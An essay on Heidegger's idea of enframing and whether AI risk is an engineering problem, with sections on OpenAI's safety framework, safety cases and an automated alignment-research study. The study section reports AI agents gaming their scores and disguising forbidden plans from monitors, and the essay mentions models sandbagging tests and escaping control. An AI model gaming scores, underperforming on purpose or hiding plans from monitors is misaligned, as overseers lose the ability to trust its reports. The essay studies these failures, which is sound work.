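# Heidegger's Enframing and AI Risk as an Engineering Problem

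## Who Heidegger was and what the dispute over AI risk is about

Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) was a German philosopher whose work shaped much of twentieth-century European thought. In lectures and essays after the Second World War, he argued that modern technology is fundamentally a way of seeing things, in which rivers, forests and eventually human beings appear as stock to order and keep on call. He called this *Gestell*, usually translated into English as "enframing". He died decades before today's AI systems existed, but some of his readers think his account bears on the worry that such systems could do great harm, and above all on the attempt to make them safe by technical means. They object that this attempt belongs to the same outlook that produced the problem.

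*Understanding Heidegger on Technology*, an essay in the technology and society journal The New Atlantis, describes Heidegger as perhaps the most divisive philosopher of the twentieth century. Many readers consider him the most original thinker of his time, others think him an obscurantist and a charlatan, and still others do not read him because he was a Nazi.

### Life and politics

Heidegger grew up in Messkirch, a small town in south-west Germany, where his father was a master cooper and a sexton in the Catholic Church. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger*, the craftwork and farming life around him strongly influenced his thought, which is consistent with the windmills and peasants' fields in his later essays on technology. At the University of Freiburg he studied theology, the natural sciences and mathematics before turning to philosophy. In 1919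 he became assistant to Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the study of how things appear in experience). He taught at Marburg from 1923, where his students included Hannah Arendt, Hans-Georg Gadamer and Hans Jonas, and published his main book, *Being and Time*, in 1927. A year later he took over Husserl's chair in Freiburg.

The university elected him rector, its head, in April 1933, shortly after Hitler became chancellor. He joined the Nazi Party on 1 May. As rector he was responsible for bringing the university into line with the party's aims. He resigned in April 1934 but stayed in the party until the regime fell. After the German surrender a denazification committee heard his case, and the French military government barred him from teaching. The Stanford Encyclopedia dates the end of the ban to 1949, when he took emeritus status. *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise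 in the Age of AI* (Thomson 2025), a short book by an American Heidegger scholar, dates his return to the classroom to 1951, after six years away. He never publicly renounced his support for National Socialism, and scholars have documented his antisemitism thoroughly.

Scholars sharply disagree about how far this history reaches into the philosophy. Julian Young holds that one can accept any of Heidegger's philosophy and remain a liberal democrat. Emmanuel Faye thinks the work is inseparable from Nazism and denies that it is philosophy at all. The question matters especially for the critique of technology, which took shape during Heidegger's nationalist years and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, echoes the Nazi praise of rural life. As late as 1966, in an interview with the magazine *Der Spiegel*, he maintained that National Socialism had gone "in the direction" of an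 adequate relationship to the essence of technology. This history is a good reason to give his authority no weight and to judge the argument by its steps, which may still hold.

### The question of being

*Being and Time* opens by asking what it *means* for something to be. More plainly, Heidegger asked what people understand when a thing makes sense to them as the kind of thing it is. Philosophers had long asked what there is and why there is anything rather than nothing, but in his view Western thought had, since Plato, neglected the question of what it means to be.

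The example of a hammer shows why he thought the question worth asking. A carpenter who picks one up may find it too heavy or just right. A scale can measure the hammer's weight but not whether it is too heavy, because that depends on the job. Heidegger concluded that a hammer in use has a different kind of being from a hammer considered as a piece of wood and steel, and that philosophy had treated the physical object as basic and its usefulness as something added. Human beings have a further kind of being, because a person's own existence is at stake for that person, which is not true of a hammer.

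He published only about a third of the book he had planned, and within a few years he gave the project up. Scholars disagree about why. Heidegger himself often said later that the book had missed the fact that the answer to his question has a history. He came to believe that what it is for a thing to be differs from one age to another. In the modern age, a thing is whatever people can represent to themselves and manipulate. In the technological age, the latest, a thing is a resource that people can order up when they want it. He thought that people mostly receive their age's understanding of being rather than choose it, and he wrote about power stations because he saw present-day machines as the most visible sign of the current understanding. He therefore claimed that the essence of technology is nothing technological.

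This required him to distinguish *ontic* from *ontological* questions. Ontic questions concern particular things and their effects, while ontological questions concern what it is for anything to be, or to show up, at all. A hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, Heidegger's own example in *The Question Concerning Technology*, will illustrate both.

Someone might ask how many homes the plant supplies, whether the dam would survive an earthquake, what happens to the fish, or who makes money from the plant. These questions are all ontic. The larger question of whether the country did well to build the plant is also mostly ontic, because people usually answer it by weighing one set of effects against another.

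Someone else might ask what the river now counts as for people who live with such plants. Heidegger answers that it has become a supplier of water power, and that it takes this character from the power station. He imagines the reply that the Rhine is surely still a river in the landscape. Perhaps, he says, but only as a sight on call for tour groups sent by the holiday industry. His claim about the tourists is open to doubt, since some of them presumably just like rivers, but his question is ontological, which makes it a different type of question from the one about the fish.

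An ontological answer is about what a thing counts as, not about anyone's private attitude toward it. An engineer may love the Rhine and paint it on Sundays, yet still treat it at work as a flow of so many cubic metres a second. Sanderson makes the same point in the introductory *Martin Heidegger on Technology*, explaining that enframing is the way the world usually looks today, not a subjective mindset. Better engineering cannot answer the ontological question either. The difference between a sound dam and a cracked one may be thousands of lives, but the river counts as the same thing in both cases.

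The line between the two kinds of question is less clear than the example suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Martin Heidegger* warns that it is hard to tell a truly ontological structure from an ontic feature of things. Heidegger himself, in lectures of 1929–30, called the distinction "completely obscure" in its essence. Anyone who wants to classify all AI safety research as ontic therefore has to justify this case by case.

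### The texts

After 1945 Heidegger worked mostly through public lectures and short essays, and most of his texts on technology began as talks. The first were four lectures he gave to a club in Bremen on 1 December 1949, titled "Insight into What Is". The lectures were "The Thing", "The Enframing", "The Danger" and "The Turning", according to the editor's introduction to "The Question Concerning Technology" in Heidegger's *Basic Writings* (1993). They contained an early version of that essay's argument, which he presented under the essay's title to the Bavarian Academy of Fine Arts in 1953. The essay was published the next year, according to CriticaLink's *Heidegger*, an online reading guide.

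Heidegger gave the lecture on language at Comburg on 18 July 1962. Torres Gregory, in *Heidegger On Traditional Language And Technological Language*, summarises its thesis as the claim that the opposition between traditional and technological language concerns the very essence of human beings. The lecture was not published until 1989, thirteen years after his death, as *Überlieferte Sprache und technische Sprache*. The *Spiegel* interview also appeared after his death, because Heidegger had agreed to talk about his political past on condition that the magazine hold the text back until then. The editors printed it five days after he died.

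| Text | Given or written | First printed | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Being and Time* | by 1927 | 1927 | the meaning of being; human existence |
| Bremen lectures | 1949 | 1994 (complete) | things, enframing and its danger |
| "The Question Concerning Technology" | 1953 | 1954 | the essence of modern technology |
| "Memorial Address" | 30 October 1955 | 1959 | two kinds of thinking; how to live with devices |
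| Lecture on traditional and technological language | 1962 | 1989 | language as information |
| "The End of Philosophy and the Task of Thinking" | 1964 | 1969 (collected) | what is left for philosophy in an age of science |
| *Spiegel* interview | 23 September 1966 | 1976 | politics, technology, what philosophy can do |

Heidegger argues through examples and the histories of words rather than numbered premises. He opens "The Question Concerning Technology" by asking his audience to follow the path of the thought and not to fix on isolated sentences. Readers have largely ignored this request. Thomson remarks that one famous line, "we are still not thinking", risks becoming banal before anyone has understood it. Readers who want an argument about AI from these texts have to supply the premises that Heidegger left unstated, and different readers supply different ones.

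### Alignment, existential risk and the dispute

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers, users or society intend. It is necessary because programmers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. They choose a measure of success and automatically adjust the system a very large number of times until it scores well. If the measure doesn't match the intended purpose, the system follows the measure.

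Suppose the owners of a video site want to offer people things they enjoy. Enjoyment is hard to measure, so the owners train the software that picks the next video to maximise the number of minutes watched. Over time the software comes to favour clips that make viewers anxious or angry, because anxious and angry viewers keep watching. The software is misaligned, meaning that it does very well at something neither the owners nor the viewers wanted, even though no part of it has broken and nobody has tampered with it. Engineers have several methods for bringing what a system does closer to what people want, such as training it on people's judgements of its output.

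An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A flood that kills ten thousand people is a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors can rebuild. Humanity could also survive but never recover, for example under a worldwide tyranny that no one is able to overthrow. Nuclear weapons brought the idea to wide public attention. Thomson describes growing anxiety after 1945 about humanity's power to extinguish life on earth at the push of a button.

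Misalignment could become an existential risk if the system were capable enough. The owners of the video site can notice the problem and switch the software off. But if a system had a mistaken goal and could stop people from correcting it, they would get no second attempt. Researchers disagree widely about how likely that is.

The engineering view treats AI risk as a hazard, new and perhaps extreme, that people can reduce as they have reduced others, by specifying what could go wrong and then building, testing and improving safeguards. The Heideggerian critic replies that the wish to control everything is itself the problem. In "The Question Concerning Technology", Heidegger observes that the will to master technology grows more urgent as technology threatens to slip from human control, and asks what becomes of that will if technology is more than a means. Thomson, writing about gene editing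 and generative AI, wants readers to step back, at least briefly, from the growing demand to act at once and control these technologies.

Heidegger thought that people remain chained to technology "whether we passionately affirm or deny it", so a campaign against AI would leave them no freer than a campaign for it. Engineers and Heideggerian critics agree that there is a danger but mean different things by it. For engineers, the danger is that AI systems will kill people or take away their power to decide their own future. On Sanderson's reading, Heidegger worried less about nuclear annihilation than about human beings living on but losing the ability to see the world in any way but the technological one. Both dangers could be real, so the critics have an objection to alignment research only if work on the engineers' danger makes Heidegger's worse or harder to see.

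## Heidegger's claim that the essence of technology is not technological

"The Question Concerning Technology" starts from two common answers to the question of what technology is, that it is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. The answers belong together, since choosing ends and making the means to them is something humans do. Heidegger calls them the instrumental and anthropological definition of technology, and he finds it correct even for the newest machines of his day. A radar station is more complicated than a weather vane, but people build both for a purpose.

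For Heidegger, a statement can be correct without being true. It can pick out something relevant about a thing and still miss what the thing is. To take an example that is not his, it is correct that a banknote is a piece of printed paper, but someone who knew only that would not know what a banknote is. He thinks the usual definition of technology as a means falls short in the same way, and he tries to get beyond it by asking what a means is.

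### From means to revealing

A means brings about an effect, so to understand means one has to understand causes. Following Aristotle, philosophers have long taught that there are four causes. Heidegger's example is a silver chalice for a religious rite. The silver is the material cause, the shape of a chalice is the formal cause, the rite is the final cause, and the silversmith is the efficient cause. Modern people hardly count the first three as causes and think of a cause as whatever produces a result.

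Heidegger thinks the Greek word for cause, *aition*, meant something to which another thing is indebted. On this view, a silver chalice owes its existence to the silver, the shape, the rite and the smith, who considers the other three and gathers them together. Making a chalice then means letting something appear that was not there before. Heidegger calls this bringing-forth (*poiesis*). He includes natural growth in it, such as the opening of a blossom, which needs no craftsman.

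Heidegger uses the word *revealing* for something hidden coming into the open. He connects it with the Greek word for truth, *aletheia*, which he takes to mean unconcealment. The word "technology" comes from the Greek *technê*, which originally meant a kind of knowledge. A shipbuilder has to envision the finished ship before he starts, and this vision brings timber and shape together and determines how he will build. Heidegger concludes that technology is a way of revealing and therefore "no mere means".

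Some of the history here is doubtful. Heidegger says that Aristotle knew no efficient cause and had no word for one, yet Aristotle's *Physics* lists the source from which a change begins as one kind of cause, with a father and a giver of advice among the examples. Heidegger can at most deny that Aristotle thought of that source as a sort of push. The argument does not depend much on the Greek, though. Its useful point is that nobody can make or use a means without already taking things to be of some kind, such as this as timber and that as a ship. One can accept this and still think a dam is a means to electricity. Heidegger himself rejects only the "merely instrumental, merely anthropological" definition, so the plain definition still holds within its limits.

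### Challenging-forth and standing reserve

Heidegger expects the objection that this account may fit a silversmith's work but has nothing to do with turbines, which depend on exact physics. He replies that modern technology is also a revealing, but of a different kind, which he calls challenging-forth. People make the "unreasonable demand" that nature supply energy for them to extract and store.

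Heidegger first contrasts a windmill with a coal field. The windmill's sails turn when the wind blows, and the miller does not unlock energy from the air to store it. People who mine a district come to see the earth there as a coal deposit. They stockpile the coal to keep the sun's warmth stored in it on call, then use its heat to make steam that keeps a factory running. Farming has changed in the same direction. The peasant left the seed to the forces of growth and watched over it, whereas agriculture is now "the mechanized food industry". Air has to yield nitrogen, the ground has to yield ore, and the ore has to yield uranium, whose energy can be used for destruction or for peaceful purposes. The aim throughout is the greatest yield at the least expense.

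Another of Heidegger's examples is the hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The pressure of the river turns turbines, which drive generators, and cables carry the current away. Heidegger compares the plant with the old wooden bridge that had joined the two banks for hundreds of years. The builders added the bridge without changing what the river was, but the engineers in effect made the river part of the power station. He also recalls Friedrich Hölderlin's hymn "The Rhine" to show how little the river in the poem has in common with the one behind the dam.

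Things that people order about in this way have become *standing reserve* (*Bestand*), stock on call for further use. Heidegger distinguishes standing reserve from an object, which stands over against the person looking at it. An airliner on a runway can be seen as an object. As part of an air service, though, it is there only to ensure that transport is possible, and every part of it must be ready for take-off. If it breaks down, the airline sends another, and the passengers hardly care which one they fly in.

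People come under the same demand. A forester who measures felled timber may seem to do the same job as his grandfather, but the timber industry now directs him, whether he knows it or not. He supplies cellulose to meet the need for paper, which goes to newspapers and magazines. Their readers swallow what they find there, so that a set of opinions, like the timber, is available on demand. Heidegger saw the same outlook in the phrase "human resources" and in talk of a clinic's supply of patients. But he holds that people never become mere standing reserve, because they also do the ordering.

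Heidegger calls this whole demand *Gestell*, or enframing. In ordinary German a *Gestell* is a rack or a frame, and he uses the prefix *Ge-* to suggest a gathering, as in *Gebirge*, a range of mountains. Enframing gathers the separate demands on coal, rivers, foresters and readers into a single demand that people reveal everything as standing reserve. He says that rods and pistons belong to technology, but that enframing is not another part of the machine.

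### What "essence" means

Heidegger claims that the essence of technology is by no means anything technological. He introduces the claim with a comparison, noting that what makes every tree a tree "is not itself a tree" that one could come across among the others.

Heidegger's comparison with trees proves very little by itself. The essence of a tree is not itself a tree, yet botanists are still the right people to ask what trees have in common. If the essence of technology were related to machines in the same way, engineers would be the right people to ask about it. The conclusion that engineers are looking in the wrong place therefore requires a different notion of essence, which Heidegger supplies only towards the end of the essay.

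Readers can take "essence" here to mean a property that all devices share, a historical way of understanding things, or a cause that produced the machines and continues to produce more of them.

Heidegger denies that the essence of technology is a property all devices share. If enframing were the class to which all devices belong, he argues, then a steam turbine, a radio transmitter and a cyclotron would each be an enframing, just as oaks and beeches are each trees. He admits that he has so far used "essence" in its usual academic sense, so his earlier comparison with the tree was a first step. He turns instead to phrases like "the essence of a state", which he takes to refer to the way a state runs itself, develops and decays. William Lovitt, who translated *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays*, explains in a note that Heidegger wants the German noun *Wesen* ("essence") to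 mean the way something pursues its course and remains through time. *Im-position*, a study of Heidegger's analysis of technology, traces a common pattern from his 1929 and 1930 inquiries into the essences of ground, truth and human freedom to his later essay on technology.

The causal reading has more support. Sanderson calls enframing "the driving force behind the technology" and says an essence is, among other things, what causes a thing. Heidegger's own language often supports this reading, as when he writes that enframing challenges people forth and that technological activity always merely responds to it. He also thinks the essence of modern technology is older than its machines. Exact physics began in the seventeenth century, before power machinery appeared in the second half of the eighteenth, and he calls physics "the herald of Enframing" because physicists already approached nature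 as a system of forces to calculate in advance.

In the forester's case, the cause is the pursuit of profit in the timber trade, and enframing is how the forest has to look for that pursuit to make sense. Enframing looks much like a cause itself, since it comes first and calls forth what follows. But Heidegger has just spent several pages arguing that producing effects is a late and narrow idea of causation, and he denies that enframing happens "somewhere beyond all human doing". If it were a cause of the industrial age, historians could also try to weigh it against the price of coal, wars and patent law. Heidegger doesn't propose a cause of that kind.

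The historical reading therefore fits the text best, and it agrees with Heidegger's plainest definition of enframing as "the way in which the real reveals itself as standing-reserve". On this reading, his remark about physics means that people had to regard nature as a calculable system of forces before they could think of harnessing it in the modern way. Historians may dispute this claim, but its meaning is clear.

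### Two reconstructions

Thomson gives the fullest defence of the historical reading. He quotes Heidegger's remark in *What Is Called Thinking?* that ours "is an age of the machine because it is the technological age", and explains that the technological outlook came before the machines and prepared the way for them. In his account, great philosophers express the understanding of being emerging in their time, which then spreads until everyone takes it for common sense. Descartes articulated the early modern understanding, in which human subjects try to master a world of objects. The technological understanding arose when people tried to master themselves as well, and the distinction between subject and object dissolved.

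Thomson traces this last understanding to Nietzsche, who on Heidegger's interpretation saw all things as forces striving against other forces for no purpose except to keep going. Nothing in such a world deserves respect, and much of it can be optimised. The link to Nietzsche comes from work that Heidegger began in the late 1930s, and "The Question Concerning Technology" never mentions Nietzsche, so a reader can accept enframing without accepting that link. Thomson's example of students who use AI to cheat is easier to check. He argues that if students see education as a way to get the best-paid job for the least work, cheating is perfectly rational, and the problem lies in how they understand education.

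Thomson also finds a deeper sense in the phrase "the essence of technology". He thinks being itself underlies the technological understanding of things and is richer than any age's understanding of it. Heidegger compared enframing to a photographic negative, and Thomson takes him to mean that someone who looks at enframing in the right way can see what it hides.

Plunkett (2021), in *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as "Resource"*, begins with the notion of a *world*, roughly the background of shared practices, ideas and social structures that makes everyday activities intelligible. He describes the essence of modern technology as a form of world-disclosure, a way in which such a background opens things up to people. He then separates two complaints in Heidegger's later writings. One is that modern technology keeps human beings from understanding, and so from being, what they most fundamentally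 are. The other is that it keeps rivers, wind and animals from being what they are.

Plunkett argues that the complaint about human beings is the more basic of the two, because it explains the other. On this view, people are essentially creatures who disclose a world, and they ought to live accordingly, which includes letting a river be a river. The power station example cannot establish either that this is the essence of human beings or that people should live in accordance with their essence. A critic can accept the first premise and still reject the second, because how people should live does not obviously follow from what they are.

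Plunkett raises difficulties of his own about the order of explanation and about Heidegger's account of human nature. He also criticises the discussion of technology for its limited treatment of class, race, gender, nationalism and colonialism. This criticism is understandable, since Heidegger's "man", who orders nature about, includes both the owner of a colonial mine and its miners. Plunkett acknowledges that his reconstruction may be historically inaccurate. He finds Heidegger's later writing metaphorical and unsystematic, and is unsure how far it contains a coherent argument.

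Heidegger leaves open how much metaphysics the word "essence" implies. Some interpreters think he was describing the deep structure of reality. Others, following the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, think he was describing what makes things intelligible to people. The second, more modest interpretation has the advantage that the way people live counts as evidence for or against it.

### Does modern technology differ in kind from craft?

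Heidegger uses the windmill and the coal field to show that modern technology is different in kind from older craft, and his stated test is whether people unlock energy in order to store it. Applied as he words it, the test gives odd results, since it makes the millpond modern and puts most large hydroelectric plants on the Rhine closer to the windmill. For centuries before anyone generated electricity, millers dammed streams so they would have water when they needed it. Most of the large Rhine plants are run-of-river, meaning they use the current as it comes and store very little.

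A defender can reply that storage was only an illustration, and that the important difference is the network, which makes current available to anyone who presses a switch. This is probably nearer to what Heidegger cared about, but it makes the difference one of degree, since people built large supply systems long before electrical grids. Rome shipped grain from Egypt and kept it in warehouses to feed the city, and ancient mine owners treated slaves as stock in nearly the full sense.

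Heidegger's own view is less stark than his examples. He calls bringing-forth and challenging-forth "fundamentally different", but adds that they are related in their essence and that the modern way of revealing originates in the older one. Skarulskis (2020), in *Tiesos prigimties problema Heideggerio technikos filosofijoje*, a Lithuanian thesis on truth in Heidegger's philosophy of technology, reports an argument by Tomas Nemunas Mickevičius for a closer connection. According to Mickevičius, Heidegger saw the beginnings of modern technology in Greek philosophy, because the Greeks modelled their idea of nature on the craftsman's experience of making things. If that is right, the craftsman is a poor contrast to the power station, because his work helped give rise to modern technology.

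Skarulskis also draws on the philosopher Arūnas Sverdiolas for a different way to mark the boundary. Worn-out tools used to go back to the earth, while modern products stay behind as waste that somebody has to process. This is a good observation about plastic, but it works less well for the past, since Roman pottery still survives in the ground.

Sanderson gives the best version of the premise. He says that people have arguably always collected and stored resources, but that only in the modern age does nearly everything appear to them as a resource. The difference is then one of scope, so comparing one mill with one power station cannot establish it. The claim depends on whether a single understanding of things prevails throughout an age.

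### Does one understanding govern an age?

Thomson argues that because everything people can make sense of *is* in some way, a change in their understanding of what it is for anything to be spreads through all their other ideas and practices. He thinks this produces a series of long, fairly stable epochs with relatively quick transitions between them, and he counts at least five in Western history. According to The New Atlantis, Heidegger believed that the technological outlook of the present epoch had taken hold in the communist East as well as the democratic West.

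The weak point is the step from "everything is" to "people understand everything in one way". In *Being and Time*, the carpenter and his hammer already have different kinds of being, though they are in the same workshop. A woman can choose her father's coffin from a price list in the morning and grieve for him in the afternoon. Thomson's own history is also evidence against a single understanding. He says that the epochs overlap, and that a better understanding of being than the technological one has been arriving for more than two centuries, in the work of Hölderlin and later Van Gogh. If so, people have had an alternative throughout the industrial age.

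Skarulskis reports critics' objection that if enframing were total, nobody inside it could notice it, and Heidegger could not have written his essay. Critics also say that the concept ignores social and historical circumstances, lumps very different technologies together, and makes technology an autonomous force. Skarulskis answers that Heidegger never meant his philosophy to be a closed system free of contradiction, and that an unresolved puzzle can still be productive. Perhaps it can, but Heidegger has a better reply. He describes total enframing as a possibility, and says people are always approaching the brink of it. He calls each way of revealing a *destining*, something that starts people off in a certain direction, and insists that it is "never a fate that compels". In a note to Heidegger's *The Turning* (1977), the translator says the word should also suggest aptness and fitness.

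Sanderson accordingly describes enframing as dominant but not complete. This makes the premise believable, but only as a generalisation with exceptions, so particular cases matter. Some support Heidegger. Sanderson notes that people who want to save the trees in a state park often argue that visitors need them for recreation, which only replaces one use with another. Others do not. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, in line with the local Māori understanding of it as an ancestor. A defender could call this another technique for managing a river. But if a defender can answer every example this way, no observation could count against the premise, and it no longer describes anything particular to this age. Showing that a piece of work treats things as standing reserve requires examining the work itself.

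### The saving power

In the last part of the essay, Heidegger quotes two lines by Hölderlin: "But where danger is, grows / The saving power also." The danger he means is the loss of every outlook but the technological one. It is hard to notice because enframing also hides the fact that it is a way of revealing. People would then assume that to be a thing is simply to be a resource, and would not see this as open to question.

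Heidegger uses "save" to mean more than rescuing something from ruin and keeping it as it was. For him it also means "to fetch something home into its essence". He argues, roughly, that enframing is a way of revealing, and that revealing always needs human beings, because things have to show up for somebody, though it is never their work alone. Enframing therefore depends on the human share in revealing even while it hides that share. Someone who stops "merely staring at the technological" and looks at enframing itself can notice this share, and so recover what Heidegger considers the dignity of human beings, which is to keep watch over how things come to light.

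Part of this argument is sound without Hölderlin's poem. If the danger is that people fail to notice something, then noticing it already removes some of the danger. Heidegger's further claim, that the saving power is rooted in the danger itself, is much weaker. He relies on the similarity between two German verbs, *währen* (to last) and *gewähren* (to grant), to conclude that only what is granted endures. He also makes the claim conditional on there being "truth in Hölderlin's words", but gives no independent reason to think there is.

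Heidegger says that looking into the danger does not yet save anyone, although it gives grounds for hope, and that people can foster the saving power "here and now and in little things". His main suggestion is art. Art is akin to technology, since the Greeks called it *technê* too, but it is also fundamentally different, so it might be a place to come to terms with technology. He adds that "no one can tell" whether art can do this. Thomson is more confident. He says that when Michelangelo carved David, he responded to possibilities in that particular block of marble instead of imposing a plan on raw material, and that people can learn to deal with other things in the same spirit.

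Heidegger does not expect a technical remedy. "Human activity can never directly counter this danger", he writes, and human achievement alone can never banish it. He leaves reflection to human beings, because whatever saves them must be "of a higher essence" than what is in danger, though akin to it. He states this principle without arguing for it.

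## What it means to treat AI risk as an engineering problem

Engineers deal with a hazard in a few steps, which they usually repeat. Suppose the cable of a passenger lift might snap. They identify that hazard and set a requirement, for example that a falling car must stop within a metre. They design a brake that grips the rails when the cable goes slack, then cut the cable of a test car and measure how far it drops. If it drops too far, they change the brake and test it again.

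On the engineering view, people can handle dangerous AI systems in the same way. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows these steps closely. OpenAI first decides which of its models' abilities to track, choosing those whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. In 2025 it tracked abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself. It then set two thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold could widen existing routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

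The word "measurable" matters most to a philosophical critic, because it excludes harms that nobody knows how to measure. OpenAI separately lists risks that do not yet meet its criteria, such as a model deliberately underperforming in tests, and is developing evaluations for them. But it is hard to imagine a test for what Heidegger called "the danger," the loss of every outlook except the technological one.

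The steps can begin with a failure instead of a forecast. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that, when a limited group of staff tried it, failed in ways the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, improved the training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The lift makers work the same way, and the method depends on failures being small enough for people to survive and study.

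### Four strengths of the view

People who call AI risk an engineering problem can mean claims of very different strength.

| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| Engineering only | AI risk is a technical problem, and no serious risk remains once engineers have solved it. |
| Engineering mainly | Other problems exist, but the technical one is the largest and deserves most of the effort. |
| Engineering helps | Technical work lowers the risk by some amount, whatever else companies and governments do. |
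| Engineering within institutions | Technical work lowers the risk only if law, outside inspection and shared standards make companies do it properly. |

The engineering-only version has few if any defenders in print, and OpenAI's leaders now reject it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek press report of 1 December, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. On this view, solving alignment would not end the risk. They add that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

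OpenAI came closest to treating AI risk as mainly an engineering problem in July 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI described this as fundamentally a machine-learning problem and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It also acknowledged related social problems and other harms, which other staff would handle. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team.

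Many company policies rest on the claim that engineering can help reduce AI risk. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed in 2023 that companies adopt written protocols for severe risks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it counts twelve such policies and describes their purpose as keeping risk "at an acceptable level". Engineers can estimate the level of risk, but they cannot determine by measurement alone which level is acceptable, or to whom.

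By 2026 OpenAI was publicly defending engineering within institutions. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote that "no company, industry, or government can meet this challenge alone" and asked for mandatory national safety rules. In May the company had published a framework that maps its safety practices onto Californian and EU law. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's position that the decision to proceed with AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices".

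Companies have commercial reasons to say such things. OpenAI has also worked out the institutional half less fully than the technical half. The December proposal would have companies show that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability limit, but it leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI favours basing the limits on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published.

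### An experiment in automating the work

The Superalignment team planned to build an AI researcher roughly as good as a human one and have it do much of the alignment work. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a limited form of this plan in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

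The researchers chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that others could already measure, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, power seeking, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one they picked three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or scenarios, and a small open model that did badly. Five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the small model on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions, and a monitoring program rejected any method that used answers from a stronger model.

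The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to perfection that training closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of its gap to 1. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 0.6 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent gains nothing by neglecting one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also held out another benchmark for each failure, and found that agents that optimised a single benchmark produced methods that did not carry over to new tests.

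The agents improved the models on all ten failures, and their best-ranked method beat the untrained model on every held-back benchmark. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The original models had only two to seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so even the larger ones were small by 2026 standards.

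For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience and a paper on one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

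Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison, for good reason. The humans submitted an idea and never learned how it did, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities. Researchers given a second attempt might have fixed some of those methods. Anthropic's summary also compares the agents' 85 per cent on deception with 20 per cent for humans, but the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. The agents' best method beat the best human one by 20 per cent.

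The check on general abilities was weak. Anthropic's summary reports that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but scores on an instruction-following test fell after the fixes for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These losses passed the check because it used so few test questions that it could detect only drops of roughly 11 to 13 points or more. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but does not show that they are unchanged.

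They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to try to get a better score by chance. In others, it copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitors relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models may not do this.

In a separate trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

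The study is good evidence that technical work reduces misbehaviour that people can already measure, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training. They think the results may not extend to problems where people cannot easily judge the answer. They suggest having humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and humans refine what the agents find. People would therefore still decide what counts as a failure, and benchmark scores do not measure whether that decision was a good one.

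### Safety cases

A test score shows how a model behaved, but someone still has to explain why the score is a reason to go ahead. Developers do this with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular kind of use. The practice comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Because the developer has to make the argument, a regulator or colleague who doubts it need only find the weak step.

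In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish four arguments a developer might make for an AI system's safety. The system may be unable to cause a catastrophe. It may be able to, but strong controls would stop it. It may be trustworthy enough not to cause one even though it could. Finally, if AI systems become much more powerful, people might defer to AI advisers that have proved credible. As models improve, developers can no longer use the first argument and have to rely on the others.

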